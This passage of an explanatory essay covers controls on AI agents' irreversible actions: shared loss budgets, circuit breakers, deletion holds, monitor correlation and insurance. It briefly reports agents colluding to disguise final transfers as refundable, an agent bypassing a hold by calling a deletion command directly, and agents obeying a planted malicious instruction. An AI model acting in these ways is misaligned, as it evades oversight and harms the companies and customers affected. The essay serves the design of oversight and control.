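| Submit a plan | Within two months | Within one month |
| Restore capital or reduce risk | Within six months, or nine if the supervisor agrees | Within three months |
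| If this fails | The supervisor can take further measures to protect policyholders | The supervisor must withdraw the insurer's licence |

If a crisis hits a large part of the market, the supervisor can extend the six months by up to seven years. This prevents many insurers from having to sell assets at the same time, but it also makes the rule weakest when many firms are in trouble together.

The database company could use two thresholds as well. With exponential losses and a 20% margin, the chance that the account ever runs out is 0.5% when it holds 31 times the average loss, and about 15% when it holds ten times. The company could review the agent when the account falls below the higher threshold and stop it below the lower one. The account would have to start well above the higher threshold, or the first failure would trigger a review.

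The company should not copy the insurers' deadlines, though, because the agent does 500,000 tasks in six months. It needs to restrict the agent, for example to read-only work, within minutes of crossing the first line, and make its recovery plan afterwards.

### One account for many agents

Suppose the company runs 40 agents, each with its own budget of 15 repair hours. If a bad update makes them all fail on the same day, they can cause 600 hours of repair work before they all have to stop. If the administrators can handle only 100 hours, the separate budgets don't keep the work within that limit.

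*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) proposes a single account that all the agents share. In its example, a company has 50 purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000, and can tolerate losses of $250,000 in a trading day. When a supplier's prices jump, every agent has reason to buy at once, and each order passes its own check.

The shared account works as follows:

1. Before an action takes effect, software outside the agent works out what type of action it is from the tool and the request. If it can't tell, it assumes the most expensive type that fits.
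2. The software estimates the loss that would remain after any refund, repair or cancellation. It uses a cautious figure, the 95th percentile, as the charge.
3. It checks the charge against the limits for the agent, for the agent's workflow and for the whole company. If the charge would break any of them, the software blocks the action. Otherwise it reserves the amount.
4. If the action goes ahead, the charge stays on the account. If someone cancels it or successfully compensates for it, the software refunds the charge.

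In the example, the company recovers 75% of an order's value on average, so it loses an average of $3,750 on a $15,000 order. But the account charges $7,800 for that order, or 52% of its value, so the $250,000 limit allows about 32 such orders.

Mohammadi simulated this company 300 times, with 1,000 time steps in each run. Each agent normally proposed a purchase about once in 2,000 steps, but for 50 steps a shared trigger raised this to once in 20. Across all agents, each run therefore had about 24 proposals in calm periods and 125 in the burst.

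| Control | Number of agents | Average loss, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Separate checks | 10 | Within the limit |
| Separate checks | 50 | 2.4 |
| Separate checks | 200 | 9.7 |
| Separate checks | 1,000 | 48 |
| Shared account | 10 to 1,000 | About 0.48 |
| Circuit breaker, instant observation | 50 | 1.03 |
| Circuit breaker, 50-step delay | 50 | 2.2 |

With 50 agents, the separate checks approved every purchase, and losses exceeded the limit in all 300 runs. The shared account kept losses within the limit in every run, which puts the true breach rate below about 1.3%.

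An order loses 25% of its value on average, but the account charges 52%, so when the account is full, the real loss is about 25/52, or 0.48, of the limit. The other half goes unused because the charges are cautious.

The circuit breaker stops all the agents once losses reach the limit. It overshoots slightly even with instant observation, because the last purchase has already gone through. A delay of 50 steps is as long as the burst, so most of the burst happens before the breaker stops the agents.

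The shared account also limits how much an agent can move by splitting one large transaction into many small ones. When Mohammadi's simulated attackers split a $1.5 million transfer into pieces small enough to pass the separate checks, all of it went through. With the shared account, $459,000 went through, however finely they divided the transfer.

The account also blocks useful work. It allowed all the ordinary purchases before the burst but only 14% of those during it, and afterwards it blocked routine purchases until the next period. Doubling the account to $500,000 would let more through, but losses then exceeded $250,000 in a third of runs. Giving each workflow its own share of the account works better. When one workflow misbehaved, capping it at 60% of the account let another workflow complete 89% of its work, up from 48%.

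### When the charges are wrong

The account limits the total charges, so it limits losses only if the charges are right. Mohammadi tested several ways they could be wrong.

When every charge was half the correct amount, losses exceeded the limit in 32% of runs. When every charge was four times the correct amount, only 5% of the proposed spending went through. Overcharging is the safer mistake because people soon complain about blocked work, but nobody notices undercharging until losses occur. When colluding agents passed off final transfers as refundable, losses exceeded the limit in 77% of runs.

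Correlated losses are harder to deal with. A price jump that makes every agent buy may also make the orders harder to cancel. If the company recovers only 25% of an order's value instead of 75%, a $15,000 order loses $11,250 on average, while the account still charges $7,800. Losses then exceeded the limit in 59% of runs. Raising the charges during the burst helped only if done almost immediately. With a five-step delay, losses still exceeded the limit in 39% of runs, and a ten-step delay was no better than doing nothing.

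Some evidence suggests that real agents react to a shared trigger in the same way. Mohammadi examined 38,452 records of agents from two public sets of tests. When agents working on different tasks met the same planted malicious instruction, an average of 84% of them took the same kind of outside action. The tests were artificial, so they don't measure how often companies will face such a trigger, but they suggest that a company shouldn't count on its agents to react independently.

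Charging the 95th percentile also fails for rare disasters. Suppose each deletion has a one in 10 million chance of causing a $20 million loss. The 95th percentile of its cost is zero, so the agents could make any number of deletions without using up any of the account. The average cost is $2, but charging that wouldn't make a $20 million loss any easier to bear.

The database company should therefore keep a second account, measured in probability. The earlier cap of 50,000 deletions a year without human approval works this way, and 40 agents sharing it equally could each make 1,250 a year. The company doesn't have to put a price on a permanent loss to keep this account, but it still needs a good estimate of how likely one is.

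The right size for a shared account also depends on the work and the model. Chen compared four kinds of work, including database changes and customer refunds, and found a 22-fold difference in the reserve needed before the software would release half of the agents' risky actions. Language models also differed in how many further actions they proposed after a refusal. A company that switches models may therefore need a different reserve for the same job.

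### The objection that AI harm has no equivalent of capital

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, doubt that reserves can work for AI agents as they do for banks and insurers. Both are economists in the US Federal Reserve System, but the paper gives their own views. They argue that capital works only under three conditions, and that harm by AI agents meets none of them.

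A bank can cover all its losses with one reserve because they are all in money, but there is no agreed way to measure a leaked customer record and a deleted table in the same unit. A dollar of capital also offsets a dollar of loss wherever it arises, while an agent's protections are not interchangeable, since spare reviewers can't restore a table. Finally, a bank's losses are reversible because later income can make up for lost money, but a leaked dataset can't be made private again.

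The second point is convincing. Review also has diminishing returns. In one of their simulations, the first unit of review capacity reduced large losses by $4,056 and the last by only $589. A company can't simply add up its safeguards and compare the total with its risk.

The third point is partly wrong, because capital can cover an irreversible loss if the loss creates a debt in money. Life insurers hold capital against deaths, which no payment reverses. An AI company can likewise hold capital against lawsuits over leaked data, and courts will set damages, even if the amount is a poor measure of what the victims lost. But Nagaraj and Lee are right that the payment doesn't undo the leak, so a large reserve doesn't justify tolerating a higher probability of a leak.

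They also calculate how much harm remains if a company relies on review and repair alone. In their example, an agent makes an irreversible transfer of at least $50,000 in about 0.59% of its work sessions, so sessions with such transfers make up about 59% of the worst 1%. The average loss in that worst 1% is therefore at least 0.59 × $50,000, or about $30,000, while the company's limit for that average is $2,500. If review and repair can't affect these transfers, no amount of either will bring the average loss within the limit.

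That "if" is an assumption that an earlier simulation in the same work doesn't make. In that simulation, reviewers block 90% of the harmful actions they examine, including irreversible ones. But they can't examine everything, and even in the best case about 6.6 sessions in 10,000 end in a catastrophe, or about 660 a year at a million sessions a year. Review helps in this model, but a company with that many sessions would still have to stop the agent from making such transfers on its own.

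### Agents that share a model

Nagaraj and Lee's other main concern is that many agents run on the same underlying model, so that one fault can affect them all. They simulated the reserve needed per agent to cover losses with 99% confidence:

| Agents | Reserve per agent |
|---|---|
| One agent | $2,245 |
| 256 independent agents | $153 |
| 256 agents on a shared model | $782 |

Pooling still saves about two-thirds of the reserve when the agents share a model, but the saving soon stops growing as agents are added. For independent agents, the reserve needed per agent keeps falling towards the average loss of $59 as the fleet grows, while agents on a shared model each need several times that, however many there are. Nagaraj and Lee emphasise that the figures are illustrative, and the size of the gap depends on how strongly the agents' failures are correlated.

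Correlated errors also limit the benefit of adding monitors. If the errors of N monitors have pairwise correlation r, averaging their readings reduces the error variance to r + (1 − r)/N times that of a single monitor. With r = 0.5, five monitors reduce it by 40%, and a million reduce it by only 50%. Five monitors that all read the same audit log are little better than one if someone tampers with the log.

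Nagaraj and Lee conclude that regulators should limit how much the financial system depends on any one model. This would help, but they point out that it wouldn't be enough. Agents that copy one another more under stress can fail together even if they run on different models.

### Whether monitoring can lower the risk of an irreversible act

Nagaraj and Lee go further for irreversible acts that nobody can intercept. If such acts occur at a constant rate Λ per year, the probability of at least one in T years is

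P = 1 − exp(−ΛT)

They conclude that this probability is the same however the company monitors the agent. If Λ = 0.005, it is 0.5% a year with one monitor or a thousand. Only removing the agent's ability to commit the act lowers Λ.

The proof is short because the assumptions contain most of the conclusion. One assumption is that the act takes no time, so nobody can stop it after it begins. Another is that nothing the monitors do beforehand affects how often such acts begin.

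The second assumption is doubtful, because a monitor can halt an agent that is behaving badly before it does anything irreversible. Suppose a faulty update halfway through the year raises Λ from 0.002 to 0.3. Without monitoring, the chance of a catastrophe that year is about 14%. If a monitor counts small violations and halts the agent three days after the update, the chance falls to about 0.35%, even though the monitor can't intercept the catastrophic act itself.

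Nagaraj and Lee let Λ vary with the agent's condition, but they assume that monitoring can't change that condition. This excludes the most obvious response, switching the agent off. Their result still holds for catastrophes that come without warning from an agent that seems to be working normally. In the example, that risk is about 0.2% a year, and no monitor can reduce it as long as the agent keeps running.

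The other assumption fails if the company puts a delay between the agent's decision and its effect. Nagaraj and Lee accept this. They count settlement delays, confirmation steps and staged commits (which carry out an action in steps, with a chance to cancel) as prevention rather than monitoring, and say that more monitoring can't replace them.

A simple calculation shows how delays and monitoring work together. Suppose the software holds every deletion for a while before carrying it out, and the time people take to notice a wrong deletion follows an exponential distribution. The table gives the share of wrong deletions that still go through:

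| Length of the hold | People notice after 12 hours on average | People notice after 4 days on average | Nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 hour | 92% | 99% | 100% |
| 48 hours | 1.8% | 61% | 100% |
| 7 days | Under 0.001% | 17% | 100% |

As Nagaraj and Lee argue, faster checking prevents no losses when actions take effect at once. Their result doesn't cover actions that are held first. With a 48-hour hold, the probability of catastrophe depends heavily on monitoring, because a hold only postpones the loss if nobody checks the action.

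Many actions that seem instantaneous can be delayed. Besides recording proposed deletions, Chen's software can show what an overwrite would change without applying it, draft a large payment for someone to approve, and hand a human operator anything that would bind an outsider. An email to a customer can also wait in an outbox, though the hold only helps until the email is sent.

At 100,000 deletions a year, a 48-hour hold keeps about 550 deletions waiting at any time, and the disk space they would free stays full. Holds also don't suit work that can't wait, such as trading. For trading agents, Nagaraj and Lee recommend a cap at the gateway to the exchange, so that an agent can't send an order above a certain size.

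A hold also has to cover every way the agent can take the action. A hold in the agent's usual tools would not have helped PocketOS, whose agent called the deletion command directly. The hold should be in the database or the cloud service, where the agent can't bypass it.

### What insurers cover now

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers should cover AI agents much more widely, because companies won't adopt them with confidence otherwise. Its contributors come from insurers, universities and AI companies. Its lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which stands to gain from wider coverage.

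Most insurance cover for AI agents is unintended. As of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in cyber, liability and other policies that don't mention such agents. Insurers have therefore not charged for the risk, and a customer may not know whether a claim would succeed. Some insurers have started to exclude AI losses explicitly, while others have begun to offer specific cover for them, but on inconsistent terms.

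The underwriters may also be too optimistic about their customers. In one survey, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In another, only one business in five said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

Under the proposal, insurers would offer explicit policies with limits in the billions of dollars by 2030. Past claims are a poor guide to systems that change every few months, so insurers would base prices partly on tests of the agents. They would also share incident data and agree on safety standards. Private insurers could cover catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions. Governments would cover losses beyond that, possibly with help from a mutual insurer owned by AI developers and from catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens.

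### Why a shared model is hard to insure

Three model providers account for over 80% of deployments, so a fault at one of them could lead to thousands of claims at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that insurers exclude such losses for now. A company's policy could therefore cover its own agent's mistakes but not a provider fault that affects many companies at once.

To see why insurers might insist on this, suppose one of them covers 1,000 companies, each with a 0.5% chance a year of a $20 million claim. It expects to pay $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, it can be 99.5% sure of having at most 12, which would cost $240 million. It needs $140 million of capital to cover the difference, or $140,000 per customer. If investors want a return of 8% a year, this adds about $11,000 to each customer's yearly premium of $100,000.

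Now suppose 0.4 percentage points of each customer's risk come from a shared model that would fail for all of them at once, and the other 0.1 points are independent. The expected cost is still about $100 million a year, but the insurer now has a 0.4% chance of owing $20 billion.

Taken literally, the 99.5% rule would exclude this disaster, because its probability is below 0.5%. The insurer could be 99.5% sure of paying at most $100 million, which premiums already cover, so the capital requirement would fall to about zero. If the chance of the shared failure rose to 0.6%, the requirement would jump to nearly $20 billion. A single-cutoff rule is therefore dangerous for agents that share a model.

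Nagaraj and Lee instead use expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. For the worst 0.5% of years, it is about $16 billion, or $16 million per customer. At a return of 8%, holding that much capital would add $1.28 million to each premium. Nobody would buy the policy, because the agent saves each company only $200,000 a year. The insurer has to exclude the shared failure, persuade a government to cover it, or hold too little capital.

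### Paying for a loss, restoring it and preventing it

Insurance can help companies survive without making accidents rarer. Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, simulated 300 firms for 300 days, with a language model making each firm's decisions about AI and insurance. They ran the simulation three times with insurance and three times without, with the same underlying risks. With insurance, an average of 1.33 firms went bankrupt instead of 4.33, and 84% of firms were using AI at the end instead of 75%.

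Three pairs of runs are too few to say much about such small numbers of bankruptcies. The 13% rise in adoption matters more. If each firm that uses AI has as many accidents as before, total accidents also rise by 13%. This may be worthwhile when the losses can be repaired, since the firms gain from using AI and insurance pays for much of the damage. But if the accidents cause irreversible harm to other people, there will be more victims, although more of them may receive compensation.

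The database company can compare its options directly. Suppose that without any of these measures, it has a 0.5% chance a year of destroying the only copy of its customers' data and would then owe them $20 million. Suppose also that a hold on deletions catches four mistakes in five, an off-site copy works nine times in ten, and the two fail independently.

| Measure | What it does | Chance of permanent loss in a year | Expected debt to customers |
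|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.5% | $100,000 |
| Insurance | Pays | 0.5% | $100,000, which the insurer pays |
| Hold with checks | Prevents | 0.1% | $20,000 |
| Off-site copy | Restores | 0.05% | $10,000 |
| Hold and off-site copy | Prevents and restores | 0.01% | $2,000 |

Unlike the other measures, insurance helps after the data is permanently lost, but it doesn't change the chance of losing it. The company should therefore use insurance to cover the risk that remains once the hold and the copy are in place.

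Insurers can also encourage prevention by charging less to companies that take precautions, or by refusing to cover those that don't. In 1894, insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment, which was then a new cause of fires. Insurers came to require its mark before covering a product, and the mark later became part of the law. An insurer could require the database company to restore a table from the off-site copy every month, and to show that its agent can't get around the hold.

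Without such conditions, insurance may make companies less careful. Yuan and colleagues held this effect constant, so their simulation can't measure it. If the database company bought a policy and then dropped the hold because it slowed the agent down, the chance of a permanent loss would rise from 0.01% to 0.05% a year. The insurer would pay the company's debts, but five times as many customers would lose their data.
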